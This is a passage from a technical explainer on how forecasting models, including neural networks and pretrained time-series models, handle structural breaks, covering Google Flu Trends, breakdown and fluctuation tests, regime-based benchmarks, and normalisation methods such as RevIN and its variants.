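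Olson and colleagues report a much closer match for the first wave, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.95. The two studies may have used different dates, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks with intense media coverage. But both studies found that the estimates were far too low. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so an estimate that is always a tenth of the true value still has a perfect correlation with it.

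Google refitted the model in September 2009 with data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version did better in the autumn wave, capturing about three-quarters of the excess illness. But in the winter of 2012–13, it overestimated the excess by a factor of 2.7. Its estimate of flu-like illness peaked at 10.6 percent of doctor visits, while the official figure peaked at 6.1 percent. The correlation for that season was again about 0.95.

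*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the estimated peak also came three weeks late and that Google recalibrated the model for the following season. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

*The Parable of Google Flu*, the best-known critique, argues that the large errors were mostly avoidable. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Forecasters can easily detect such persistent errors, and partly correct them, once the official figures arrive. A simple projection from older CDC figures had a mean absolute error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google's model. Combining the two and correcting for recent errors reduced the error to 0.232. The search data was therefore still useful, but the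 model needed regular correction.

The cause of the later overestimates is less clear. Heavy news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, but it can't easily explain errors that lasted two years. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which could have increased flu-related queries. Outsiders could not settle the question, because Google never published the 45 queries.

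## Tests that expose slow adaptation

To measure how quickly a network adapts, a modeller has to score the forecasts made soon after a break separately from the rest. Some tests need only the forecast errors and the dates of the breaks. Others compare the network's forecasts with the best possible ones, so they need artificial data, because nobody can calculate the best possible forecast for a real series.

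### Counting from the break

The modeller first lists the breaks in the test data and numbers the forecast origins around each one. Origin 0 is the last observation of the old regime, and origin 1 is the first of the new. With a horizon of 24, forecasts from origins −23 to 0 extend past the break before any evidence of it appears, so the modeller groups them separately. For later origins, the modeller averages the errors at each origin number across all the breaks and plots the averages in order.

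The peak error and the recovery time summarise the curve. Recovery time is the number of steps until the error falls below a chosen threshold and stays there. Both belong beside the overall average, as the running example shows. The table covers forecasts 24 steps ahead from origins 0 to 95, without noise. The two methods with a fitted slope add 24 times that slope to the last observation.

| Method | Average miss | Peak miss | Steps until the miss is below 5 |
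|---|---|---|---|
| Slope fitted to 96 observations | 24 | 48 | 77 |
| Slope fitted to 24 observations | 6 | 48 | 19 |
| Last value repeated | 24 | 24 | Never |

Repeating the last value and fitting a slope to 96 observations have the same average miss, although repeating the last value never improves and the fitted slope recovers completely. Repeating the last value has the lowest peak miss only because it never forecast the climb. Both fitted slopes have an unavoidable peak miss of 48 at origin 0, so only the recovery time distinguishes the long window from the short one.

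Real breaks differ in size, and the largest would dominate a plain average of the errors. The modeller can prevent this by dividing each error by the size of the break or by the average error before it. For measuring recovery time, the error of a model fitted only to data from the new regime is a fairer threshold than the error before the break. If the new regime is noisier than the old one, even a perfect forecaster's error never returns to its earlier level.

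The curve also depends on accurate break dates. If the modeller estimates them from the data and some are ten steps off, averaging flattens and widens a short peak. Logged events, such as a tariff change, give better dates, and artificial breaks, like the jumps in the SynForecast experiment, give exact ones. If there are only a few breaks, it makes sense to also plot a separate curve for each.

### Testing for a forecast breakdown

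Related econometric tests check whether a model's errors have grown by more than chance would explain. *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) defines a forecast breakdown as performance that is significantly worse on later data than on the data used to fit the model.

An earlier version of the article, Giacomini and Rossi (2005), sets out the steps. For each later forecast, the tester takes its loss, such as its squared error, and subtracts the model's average loss on the fitting data. The difference is called the surprise loss. The test statistic is

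√n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂,

where n is the number of later forecasts and σ̂ measures how much the top of the fraction varies by chance. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 4 on its fitting data and 5 over 100 later forecasts. If σ̂ is 5, the statistic is 10 × 1 / 5 = 2, which is above the limit of 1.64 for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The estimate of σ̂ has to allow for the correlation between neighbouring errors, which is strong when horizons overlap.

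Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to forecasts of American inflation from the Phillips curve, a model that links inflation to unemployment, and found some evidence of a breakdown. They then regressed the surprise losses on economic conditions and found that volatile inflation and changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour played a key role. The same regression could help forecast future breakdowns.

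A rise in noise alone can produce a significant result, as in the earlier bus ride example, so such a result does not prove that a forecaster is extrapolating an old trend.

Overfitting can also produce a significant result, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data even when nothing has changed. Giacomini and Rossi provide a correction, but their theory assumes a model with a fixed number of coefficients and a long record. For a network with many thousands of weights, the error on a validation block from before the break is probably a fairer baseline than the training error.

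The test can also miss slow adaptation. Its statistic averages over the whole later period, so a short burst of large errors after a single break may not produce a significant result. If the fitting data already contained breaks to which the model adapted slowly, its average loss there was high, so the same slowness later would not make the loss unusually high by comparison.

Small changes in the process are hard to detect. When the tester fits and scores a model with the same loss, the coefficients start near the minimum of that loss, where small errors barely increase it. With an input of variance 1, a coefficient that is wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. According to Giacomini and Rossi, ordinary tests for structural breaks have more power against permanent changes, while theirs can have more power against recurring breaks that the model ignores.

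The tester can leave the model fixed or refit it as new data arrive. Yamamoto and a co-author (2018) recommend keeping it fixed, because refitting contaminates the comparison and reduces the test's power. Their advice suits a network that will stay frozen, but not one its owner plans to retrain.

### Tracking two forecasters over time

In 2010, the same two economists also published the fluctuation test, which compares two forecasters over time. At each origin, the tester subtracts one forecaster's loss from the other's. The tester then averages these differences over a window that moves through the record, divides by a measure of their noise and plots the result. If the line crosses a boundary at any point, the two forecasters were not equally accurate throughout. The boundary is further out than in an ordinary test of one average, because searching many windows gives more chances to find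 a large difference.

Averaging errors over a window that covers the recovery from a break can reveal differences that an overall average dilutes. In the earlier example, model A's average error was 0.03 lower than model B's across 5,000 origins with one break. In a window of 200 origins that covers the whole recovery, model B's average error is 1.6 lower than model A's.

The window still has to suit the length of the recovery. With 2,000 origins in the window, model B's advantage after the same break is only 0.07, while a window of 20 origins may be too noisy to show any advantage.

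The fluctuation test also can't detect a fault that both forecasters share. If two networks extrapolate the same old trend for 50 steps, the difference between their losses stays near zero. The comparison should include a method that adapts quickly, such as a line fitted to a short window, even if it is less accurate in calm periods.

### Traffic speeds

Another approach is to sort the forecasts by regime and report a separate error for each regime. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for three pretrained models, two from the Chronos family and one version of Moirai. The models received 14 hours of motorway speeds, recorded every five minutes, and forecast up to an hour ahead.

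The researchers called a period free-flowing if every speed in it was above 55 miles per hour, congested if every speed was below 25, and a transition otherwise. The table shows the range across the three models for forecasts 60 minutes ahead.

| Measure | San Francisco Bay Area | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, all periods | 3.0–3.1 mph | 5.8–6.2 mph |
| Mean absolute error, transitions | 11.0–11.3 mph | 9.7–10.0 mph |
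| Transition speeds inside the 90% intervals | 55–72% | 68–80% |

Most periods in the Bay Area are free-flowing, so the overall error there obscures an error during transitions that is more than three times as large. Chronos-Bolt's 90 percent intervals, which should contain nine outcomes in ten, contained only 54.9 percent during Bay Area transitions.

Wang and colleagues do not attribute these errors to old trends. At the edge of a traffic jam, the speed an hour later is likely to be near 65 or near 15, but the models centre their intervals on speeds between about 30 and 45, which rarely last. If the two outcomes were equally likely, any single forecast between them would have an expected absolute error of 25.

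Attempts to fix the intervals support this explanation. Coverage in Bay Area transitions rose only to 56.1 percent when the researchers widened Chronos-Bolt's intervals after recent misses, but to 71.2 percent when they replaced some of its simulated futures with speeds from each sensor's own history.

How the researchers sorted the periods also inflates the transition error. They assigned each period to a regime by the speeds that the models had to forecast, so the transition group contains many of the hours when something unexpected happened. Suppose traffic breaks down on one morning in ten, without warning. A forecast of free flow then has the lowest absolute error, but sorting by outcome would group together the mornings when it is wrong. A simple lookup of what had followed similar speeds in the past had a transition error of 11.05 mph in the Bay Area, no better or worse than the pretrained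 models.

The numbers also come from sensors the researchers chose for frequent congestion. At ordinary sensors, transitions would be rarer, and an overall average would reflect them even less. A test of slow adaptation would have to group the forecasts by what had already happened when each forecast was made, for example by the time since the speed first dropped below 25.

### Epidemic waves

COVID-19 forecasts are a large record of how forecasters handled real turning points. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams had made one to four weeks ahead. Few of the models were neural networks, so the results mainly show how hard the turning points were for forecasters in general.

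The researchers divided the weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases, using estimates of how many people each infected person went on to infect. They compared each model with a baseline that repeated the latest weekly count and based its uncertainty on past changes. Over the whole period, only seven of 22 sets of state-level forecasts beat this baseline. Most models scored worst when cases were rising and next worst when they were falling. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95 percent intervals.

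Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as rising if it gave at least a 75 percent chance that cases would increase. Rising forecasts were most common for peak weeks, ahead of even the weeks when cases were still rising. Many forecasts for the low phase predicted further falls. Both results are consistent with a forecaster that extends a trend after it has ended.

However, the teams generally predicted too few cases while cases rose and too many while they fell. At the peak, most still predicted too few, although several predicted too many. These forecasts resemble those of the earlier example forecaster that extends only 80 percent of the fitted slope, since they continued each trend too weakly and for too long.

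Most models scored better at the turning points, in peak and low weeks, than in the weeks between, and the most common forecast overall was for no clear change. If Lopez and colleagues had reported only scores, readers could easily have overlooked the late forecasts of rising cases. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021, after their prediction intervals had repeatedly missed the outcomes during surges.

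Changes in reporting may account for some of the errors. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* (2026) also found notably worse forecasts in the early pandemic and the Omicron wave, when reporting patterns differed most from those in other periods. Lopez and colleagues got much the same results after removing weeks with revised or outlying counts, so data problems are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

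### Separating unpredictable from avoidable error

A high error in one regime can mean that the future was hard to predict, that the forecaster did badly, or both. For squared error, it is possible to separate the two exactly. Let Y be the outcome, Ŷ the model's forecast and μ the mean of the possible outcomes given the history, which is the best forecast under squared error. The miss is then

Y − Ŷ = (Y − μ) + (μ − Ŷ).

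Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because Y is as far above μ as below it on average. What remains is

expected squared error = variance of Y + (Ŷ − μ)².

Expected squared error is the sum of the variance, which is unpredictable, and the squared distance from the best forecast, which a better forecaster could remove. When the range of bus ride times widens from 28–32 minutes to 20–40, with all times in each range equally likely, the variance rises from 1.3 to 33, but a 30-minute forecast is still the best one, so its distance stays at zero. In the running example, suppose the noise has a variance of 100 and a forecast misses the new line by 24 units. The expected squared error is then 676, of which 576 comes from the distance.

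Calculating μ requires knowing the process, so researchers need artificial data. *Beyond Average Error Through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (Lin, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 forecasters on generated pairs of series that differed in a single property. Fifteen were networks trained on the series, five were pretrained models and four were statistical methods. Each received the last 512 values and forecast up to 192 steps ahead.

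One test compared two versions of a series that switched at random between two levels, staying at each level for an average of 33 steps in one version and 4 in the other. With faster switching, 14 of the 24 forecasters, including all five pretrained models, had a higher squared error but were closer to the best possible forecast. An ordinary benchmark would have shown only the higher error.

This can happen because the best forecast depends on how fast the series switches. Ten steps after a known level, the slower series is still more likely to be at that level, so the best forecast is 54 percent of the way from the midpoint towards it. For the faster series, the best forecast is practically at the midpoint. If the two levels are 1 unit above and below the midpoint, the variance from switching alone is 0.71 for the slower series and almost 1 for the faster one. A forecaster that moves towards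 the middle too soon therefore looks bad on the slower series and nearly ideal on the faster one, although its expected error is higher on the faster series. By contrast, repeating the last value was further from the best forecast under faster switching, because the last level went out of date sooner.

Each series in this experiment kept the same switching rate from start to finish, and the researchers fitted the 15 trained networks separately to the slower and faster versions, so the experiment doesn't measure recovery from a break. They included a break in a different experiment, where they generated four linked series, strengthened the links partway through, and kept the model weights frozen. Across six models and three sizes of break, distance from the best forecast accounted for only 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the increase in expected squared error. The rest came from the series themselves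 becoming less predictable.

A frozen forecaster could easily do worse after a change of slope than it did on the linked series, which had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Those series fluctuated around a constant mean, and the best forecast returned to that mean within a few dozen steps both before and after the break. The best forecast also used the strengthened links from the moment of the break, when no real forecaster could have known about them, so part of the small distance between the frozen and best forecasts was unavoidable.

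### Patterns that did not replicate

Lin and colleagues also tested whether their most striking results were due to chance. After examining ten random series for each setting, they wrote down five patterns and how they would test them, then generated three new batches of ten. Only one pattern held in every batch: for an average of four forecasters, faster switching reduced the distance from the best forecast at leads 169 to 192. The researchers could not establish why. The explanation for shorter leads does not apply, because the best forecast at such long leads is practically the same for slow and fast switching.

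One pattern that did not hold up in the new series involved TSMixer, a network built from simple layers that combine values across time and across series. In the original series, a steeper trend clearly moved its forecasts further from the best ones, and the gap seemed to grow towards the end of the horizon. In the 30 new series, the difference between late and early leads averaged −0.016, with a 95 percent interval from −0.040 to 0.009, which did not support growth with lead time.

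Another prediction was that faster switching would increase the distance from the best forecast at leads 1 to 24, but the distance decreased in all three batches. These failures suggest that recovery curves based on only a few breaks can mislead. A modeller who notices an interesting curve should test it on breaks that weren't used to select it.

Test results can also depend on the lead. When Lin and colleagues ranked the forecasters by how much the changes affected them, the rankings for leads 1 to 24 and leads 97 to 192 had a correlation of only 0.62. A recovery curve for next-hour forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to recovery in next-day forecasts.

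### False breaks

If a test contains only real breaks, the forecaster that reacts most readily will often do best. *TS-Fault* includes a test that inserts false changes, which penalises models that react too readily. It covers 21 models and six datasets on energy, electricity use and weather. Each model receives 336 values and forecasts the next 96, once from the original input window and once from an altered one.

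For the regime fault, the researchers choose a point in the window, usually near an existing change. From there on, they alter the slope, level, seasonal pattern and noise of the series, with a gradual transition. They also delete blocks of readings, mainly around the transition, and fill the gaps with substitute values. The true future stays the same, so the false change would not affect a perfect forecaster's predictions.

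The table shows each model's mean squared error on the original windows and the median increase in error after a regime fault. LSTM and GRU are recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time.

| Model | Error on original windows | Median increase after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.73 | 9% |
| GRU | 0.68 | 26% |
| N-BEATS | 0.45 | 15,000% |
| DLinear | 0.56 | 25,000% |
| Last value repeated | 1.24 | 27,000% |
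| PatchTST | 0.55 | 37,000% |
| Chronos | 0.61 | 69,000% |
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 87,000% |

*TS-Fault* interprets these results as evidence that pretrained models are fragile. Among all 21 models, those with lower errors on the original windows tended to have larger percentage increases in error across the four fault types the researchers tested. Percentages exaggerate the contrast when the original error is small, but the three pretrained models also had the largest absolute increases.

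The results for LSTM and GRU are harder to interpret. A forecaster that always predicted the average of its training data would show no increase in error, because it ignores the input window. The two recurrent networks may have learned to discount implausible inputs, or they may respond little to any recent values. If they respond little to recent values, they would also respond slowly to a real break, which *TS-Fault* does not test.

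The inserted changes were also very large. Averaged over all four fault types, the error from repeating the last value rose from 1.24 to about 130, and the regime fault did the most damage. A simple check for impossible readings might catch many changes this large before they reach the forecaster. The ranking could differ if the inserted break resembled the real ones in the same data.

Artificial faults do have an advantage for testing pretrained models, whose training data is unknown. Even if a model has memorised the original series, it has not seen the particular change that a tester inserts. In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) give the unknown training data as a reason for such tests.

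### Real and false breaks together

A real break and a false one can produce the same input window, and the forecaster then has to make the same forecast for both. Suppose the readings in the running example have fallen for eight steps, from 100 to 92. In another 24 steps, the true value will be 68 if the series has turned, or 132 if the gauge is faulty and the series has kept climbing.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Miss if the fall is real | Miss if the fall is false |
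|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the new slope | 68 | 0 | 64 |
| Adds a slope fitted to 96 readings | 115 | 47 | 17 |
| Ignores the fall | 132 | 64 | 0 |

In a test with only real breaks, following the new slope looks perfect. With only false ones, ignoring the fall does. If a share q of such falls are real, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is

132 − 64q.

At q = 0.5, this is 100, and the slope fitted to 96 readings has an average squared error of about 1,250, compared with 2,048 for either extreme. A slow forecaster can therefore be the right choice where faulty readings are common, even though its recovery curve after real breaks looks poor.

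A fair test needs both real changes in trend and sensor faults, in roughly the proportion the forecaster will meet in use. Repair logs can help estimate that proportion if they record how many past alarms turned out to be sensor faults. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of break shows whether the forecaster can tell them apart as readings accumulate. If it can, it will follow a real change within a few steps and return to the old trend soon after a faulty gauge starts working again.

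## Normalising the input window

Changing the input, without changing the weights, may be enough to fix a network that forecasts badly at unfamiliar levels. In *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (2022), Kim, Kim and colleagues proposed rescaling every input window by its own mean and spread, then reversing the rescaling on the forecast. This method, RevIN, is now common in forecasting networks. It handles a new level well but helps much less when a trend has changed direction.

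### From window to forecast

RevIN first calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the L values in the window. It then subtracts μ from each value and divides by σ:

x̃ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ.

The network receives these normalised values and produces a normalised forecast zₕ for each lead h. The last step converts the forecast back to the original units:

ŷₕ = μ + σ × zₕ.

The optional learned scale α and shift β are the same for every window. With them, the network receives α × x̃ᵢ + β, and the last step uses (zₕ − β) / α in place of zₕ. For data with several variables, the published code, *RevIN*, calculates a separate mean and standard deviation for each variable in each window.

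At the end of the climb in the running example, the window runs from 5 to 100, with a mean of 52.5 and a standard deviation of 27.7. The normalised window runs from −1.71 to 1.71. To continue the climb, the network has to output 2.58 at lead 24, which converts back to 52.5 + 27.7 × 2.58, or 124.

Adding 1,000 to every value raises the mean by 1,000 but leaves the normalised window unchanged, so the forecast becomes 1,124. A network trained only on values between 5 and 100 can therefore work just as well above 1,000, provided the series behaves the same way there. Normalisation fixes the failure that Hewamalage and colleagues plotted above the training range.

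### Testing the parts separately

Berthelier and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift. In a temporal shift, the inputs change over time, and in a spatial shift, they differ between series, as when one solar plant is much larger than another. The third, conditional shift, is their term for concept shift, which can also occur between series. Rescaling each window could help with the first two.

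To find out which parts of RevIN matter, they trained the transformer PatchTST with and without each part. They then tested it on later dates and on electricity users or sensors that were not in the training data. The table shows the mean squared errors, averaged over five runs, for forecasting 24 time steps from the previous 168.

| Dataset | No normalisation | One mean and spread for all training data | RevIN | RevIN, trained on normalised errors |
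|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Road traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

RevIN's gain on electricity use is very large, but much of it comes from transfer between users of different sizes. For users in the training data, RevIN still reduced the error at later dates from 20.56 with global scaling to 8.52.

The learned scale and shift were redundant. Removing them left the errors at 0.93, 1.31 and 7.30. The last step reverses the same scale and shift, so they can't move the forecast above or below the window's mean, and the network has to learn to do that itself.

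Berthelier and colleagues also tried a version with an extra scale and shift on the output, set in advance for each group of series. On artificial data with one rising group and one falling group, it reduced the normalised error by about 15 percent. It did not work on real data, where the gap between the window's mean and the horizon's mean was not constant. In the running example, the next 24 values average 60 units above the window's mean during the climb, but 60 units below it once the window contains only falling values. A fixed shift learned during the climb would therefore continue the old trend after the series had turned.

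The last column of the table shows results when the training error is measured before the conversion back to original units. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that this helps because it gives small-scale and large-scale windows equal weight. In original units, doubling σ quadruples a window's squared error, so the largest-scale series dominate the training.

On traffic data, RevIN's error was about 12 percent higher than with global scaling. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that normalising each window pushed the training and test data further apart, citing a rise in the energy distance between them from 0.32 to 0.92. But energy distance depends on the units, and global scaling, which only changes the units, raised it even more, to 1.39. The loss of useful information about the level seems a more likely cause of the higher error, although the experiment did not isolate it.

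### One ramp for every trend

A straight climb with slope b has a standard deviation of about b × L / √12. Dividing by it leaves a normalised slope of

√12 / L,

which is 0.036 per step for L = 96, whatever the value of b. In the absence of noise, a climb of 1 unit per step and a climb of 100 units per step give the network exactly the same input. If the network has learned to continue climbs, it will do so at every level and every steepness.

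This is useful when trends of all sizes behave alike, but harmful when steepness helps predict how long a trend will last. Suppose that trends of 1 unit per step last 1,000 steps on average and trends of 10 units per step last only 50. By the earlier formula for trends that may end at any step, the best forecasts rise by 23.7 and 18.8 times the slope over 24 steps. A network that receives the same ramp in both cases has to use one multiple for both. If the two kinds are equally common, training on normalised squared errors leads to about 21.3, which is too low for the gentle trends and too high for the steep ones. Training in the original units leads to about 18.9, because errors on the steep trends count a hundred times as much. (With noise, the network could partly distinguish the two, since the same noise is smaller relative to a steep trend.)

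Normalisation also removes information about the absolute level, such as how close a series is to its upper limit. Suppose a car park has 500 spaces. On one day the number of parked cars climbs steadily from 205 to 300, and on another from 405 to 500. The two windows are identical after normalisation, so a network that correctly forecasts 324 cars on the first day will forecast 524 on the second.

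The normalised values preserve the direction of the trend, but μ and σ don't depend on the order of the values. They are the same for a climb from 5 to 100 as for the same values in reverse. RevIN therefore restores the same level and spread in both cases, and only the network inside can distinguish them.

That network may still handle falls badly. Toner and Darlow prove that a linear layer inside RevIN gives forecasts of the form

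ŷₕ = Σ (wᵢ × xᵢ) + cₕ × σ, with Σ wᵢ = 1.

The weights automatically satisfy the level condition, but they need not satisfy the slope condition. The constant cₕ is also a problem because σ is positive whether the series climbs or falls, so a positive cₕ raises the forecast in both cases.

If the training data contain only clean climbs, every normalised window is identical, so training can't determine how to divide the rise between the weights and the constant. If each supplies half, the network forecasts every climb correctly, with 12 of the 24 units at lead 24 coming from the constant. When the window contains only falling values, the weights lower the forecast by 12 units, but the constant still raises it by 12, so part of the old trend survives normalisation. In the running example, 96 steps after the turn, the forecast at lead 24 would stay at 4 while the series falls to −20.

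### A jump inside the window

Suppose a series is steady at 50, then jumps to 60 and stays there. When a quarter of the window lies after the jump, the window's mean is 52.5, which is 7.5 below the new level, and its standard deviation is 10 × √(¼ × ¾) = 4.33. To keep the forecast at 60, the network has to output a normalised value of 7.5 / 4.33 = 1.73 at every forecast step.

| Share of the window after the jump | Shortfall of the mean | Added spread | Output needed to stay at 60 |
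|---|---|---|---|
| 1 value of 96 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| One quarter | 7.5 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| One half | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Three quarters | 2.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

A network can produce these outputs by repeating the last normalised value, so RevIN does not force an error. But on series that fluctuate around a constant level, the best forecast is usually close to the window's mean, which corresponds to an output of zero. A network that has learned to output zero would forecast 52.5 when a quarter of the window is new, and would reach 60 only when no old values remain.

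The added spread also magnifies ordinary errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.2 in the network's output normally becomes a forecast error of 0.2 units. When half the window falls after the jump, the same output error becomes a forecast error of about 1 unit.

Apart from noise, the size of the jump makes no difference to the normalised window, so a jump of 1,000 gives the same input as a jump of 10. This keeps the inputs in a familiar range even after a huge break, but the network can't use the size of a clean jump to determine its forecast.

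### Variants of the method

NLinear subtracts the last value instead of the mean, so its reference point follows a jump immediately. After the slope reverses, it still responds only as fast as its fixed weights allow.

The benefit of this change depends on the data. Zeng and colleagues compared NLinear with DLinear on ETTh2, a dataset of hourly loads and oil temperatures from electricity transformers. At 720 hours ahead, NLinear's mean squared error was 0.394 and DLinear's was 0.605. NLinear did worse on exchange rates 720 days ahead, with an error of 1.033 against 0.643 for DLinear.

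In *Non-stationary Transformers*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to keep the benefits of normalisation while restoring the information it removes. They found that transformers trained on normalised windows produced almost the same attention weights for very different series. Attention weights determine how much each position in the window contributes to the result. The network calculates them by comparing vectors called queries, Q, with vectors called keys, K, and converting the scores into shares that add up to 1.

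Under simplifying assumptions, including a linear first layer, Liu and colleagues show that the attention scores for the raw window equal σ² times the scores for the normalised window, plus a term that depends on the mean. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give attention shares of 73 and 27 percent. Doubling the window's spread changes the scores to 4 and 0, and the shares to 98 and 2 percent. Their method learns two factors to use in place of σ² and the mean term, and applies them inside the attention calculation.

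This could help in the car park, because the network regains access to the level. It doesn't specifically help with a reversed slope, since the mean and spread don't show the direction. Attention weights vary with the data, so a transformer could learn to favour values after a bend, but it could also learn that with ordinary normalisation. Liu and colleagues report that the full method reduced a standard transformer's mean squared error by 49 percent. The standard transformer had neither normalisation nor the restored information, so the result doesn't show how much the restored information contributed.

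Two other methods, Dish-TS and SAN, do not assume that the window's mean and spread are right for the forecast. Dish-TS learns one function to set the level and scale for the input and another to set them for the output. SAN cuts the window into slices, normalises each slice separately, and predicts the means and spreads of future slices from those of past ones.

Either method could respond directly to a reversed slope, because the level it predicts can fall. In the running example with slices of 24 values, the slice means change as follows.

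| Steps after the turn | Means of the four slices in the window | True mean of the next slice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5, 40.5, 64.5, 88.5 | 87.5 |
| 24 | 40.5, 64.5, 88.5, 87.5 | 63.5 |
| 48 | 64.5, 88.5, 87.5, 63.5 | 39.5 |

A rule that adds the latest change between slices would forecast 86.5 after 24 steps, which is 23 units too high, and would be right after 48. The least-squares slope for the whole window does not reach zero until then. But SAN has to learn its rule from past data, and if that data contains only climbs, "add 24 to the last slice mean" fits just as well as adding the latest change. The old trend then moves from the forecasting network into the part that predicts the means. Berthelier and colleagues add that Dish-TS needs careful regularisation, meaning extra constraints during training, to learn its output function.

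Ye, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Frequency Adaptive Normalization For Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* that a mean and a variance can describe only basic trends. They normalise the main frequencies in the window to deal with changing seasonal patterns.

### Non-linear rescaling

All the methods so far transform each value by adding or subtracting something and multiplying or dividing by something. Such a transformation can't change the shape of a distribution, so a few extreme values remain extreme. Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *NoRIN*, replace it with

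z = ε + δ × arcsinh((x − m) / s),

where m is the window's median and s is the median distance of its values from m. The function arcsinh is almost linear near zero but grows only logarithmically for large values. With δ = 1 and ε = 0, a value that lies 1 × s above the median becomes 0.88 and a value that lies 100 × s above it becomes 5.3. The setting δ controls the strength of the compression, and ε corrects for skewness.

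When Zhang and Xiao trained these two settings together with the network, the transformation drifted back towards a linear one within a few epochs (passes through the training data). They therefore fixed the settings before training, starting from a statistical fit and searching for the values with the lowest validation error.

NoRIN had a lower error than RevIN in 83 of 90 combinations of network, dataset and horizon, and its mean squared error was 0.056 lower on average across all 90. A quarter of that average difference comes from one combination, the network TimesNet forecasting exchange rates 720 days ahead. There, RevIN's error averaged 2.27 over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.93, so at least one run evidently went badly wrong. In many other combinations, the difference was tiny. NoRIN also had the advantage of a search that tried 60 settings per combination, whereas RevIN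 has no such settings to tune.

The transformation preserves order, so a falling series still falls afterwards. The median and s are the same for a climb and its mirror image. So although NoRIN may reduce the damage from spikes, it has no mechanism for detecting a reversed slope sooner.

### Contradictory results

The median and median distance can also replace the mean and standard deviation without arcsinh. In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) compared this robust version with RevIN, using DLinear with 336 inputs. The table shows some of their mean squared errors.

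| Dataset and horizon | DLinear alone | With RevIN | With the robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, 720 hours | 0.340 | 0.222 | 0.228 |
| Exchange rates, 96 days | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Exchange rates, 720 days | 0.346 | 0.842 | 0.797 |
| Electricity use, 96 hours | 13.28 | 104.02 | 12.92 |
| Electricity use, 720 hours | 24.97 | 36.77 | 24.91 |

The most striking result is the 683 percent increase in error on electricity use at 96 hours. Fu and Yang attribute it to extreme outliers that distort the mean and standard deviation. But the size of the increase is unreliable, because two other experiments in the same paper also applied RevIN to this dataset at the same horizon and produced errors of 127.7 and 195.0.

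The data may be part of the problem. Zeng and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 0.140 for DLinear on electricity use with the same window length and horizon, about a hundredth of Fu and Yang's figure. The mean absolute errors were much closer, at 0.237 for Zeng and colleagues and 0.396 for Fu and Yang, so a few very large errors probably account for most of Fu and Yang's squared error.

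Their outlier measure, the standard deviation divided by the median distance, averaged more than 500 million on this dataset. A ratio that large suggests the median distance was almost zero, which happens when at least half the values in a window are identical. Berthelier and colleagues found long stretches in their data where missing readings had been set to zero. They removed those windows, along with several electricity users with too many missing values. On the remaining electricity data, RevIN reduced DLinear's error in all four combinations of window and horizon. The failure Fu and Yang reported may therefore reflect missing readings more than real changes in electricity use.

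The exchange-rate result is harder to dismiss, because Zeng and colleagues also found a higher error at 720 days when they subtracted the last value. This may be because an exchange rate's absolute level helps predict its return towards a usual range. Yet in Zhang and Xiao's tests, RevIN raised DLinear's error only slightly at the same horizon, from 1.142 to 1.164. The effect appears to depend on details of the set-up.

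Fu and Yang also tested a rule for choosing the method for each dataset. They used RevIN where changes were frequent near the end of the window, because they expected sensitive statistics to follow a new regime sooner, and a robust version elsewhere. This rule had the worst average rank of the five methods, largely because it assigned RevIN to electricity use. Reversing the rule gave the best result on a sample of the same data, but by then they already knew which method had failed there.

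They recommend the simple robust version as the default, including for datasets with frequent breaks. They profiled 11 datasets but published forecast errors for only three, and they did not score the periods after breaks separately. The robust version's clear drawback is that it responds late to a real jump. When a quarter of the window lies after a jump of 10 units, the median is still near the old level, almost 10 units from the new one, while the mean is 7.5 units away. The median moves to the new level only when the new values make up about half the window. Until then, it mostly ignores them, as it would faulty sensor readings.

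### Which changes normalisation addresses

RevIN is best suited to changes in level and variability, and takes full effect once the old values have left the window. In the earlier bus example, the range of journey times widened from 4 minutes to 20, so σ is five times as large when the window contains only journeys made after the roadworks began. A network that forecasts a range of outcomes will then widen that range fivefold without retraining.

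When the slope of a trend changes, RevIN adjusts the steepness of the forecast, but the network still has to detect the turn. RevIN does even less when the relation between variables changes. After a household replaces its gas boiler with a heat pump, RevIN rescales temperature and electricity use separately, and the network still applies the relation it learned from the boiler years. Correcting that relation requires new weights or a learned corrector, and both need data from after the change.

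## Updating the model after deployment

Updating the weights requires new data, and the label delay applies to those data too, because a training pair is complete only H steps after its input window ends.

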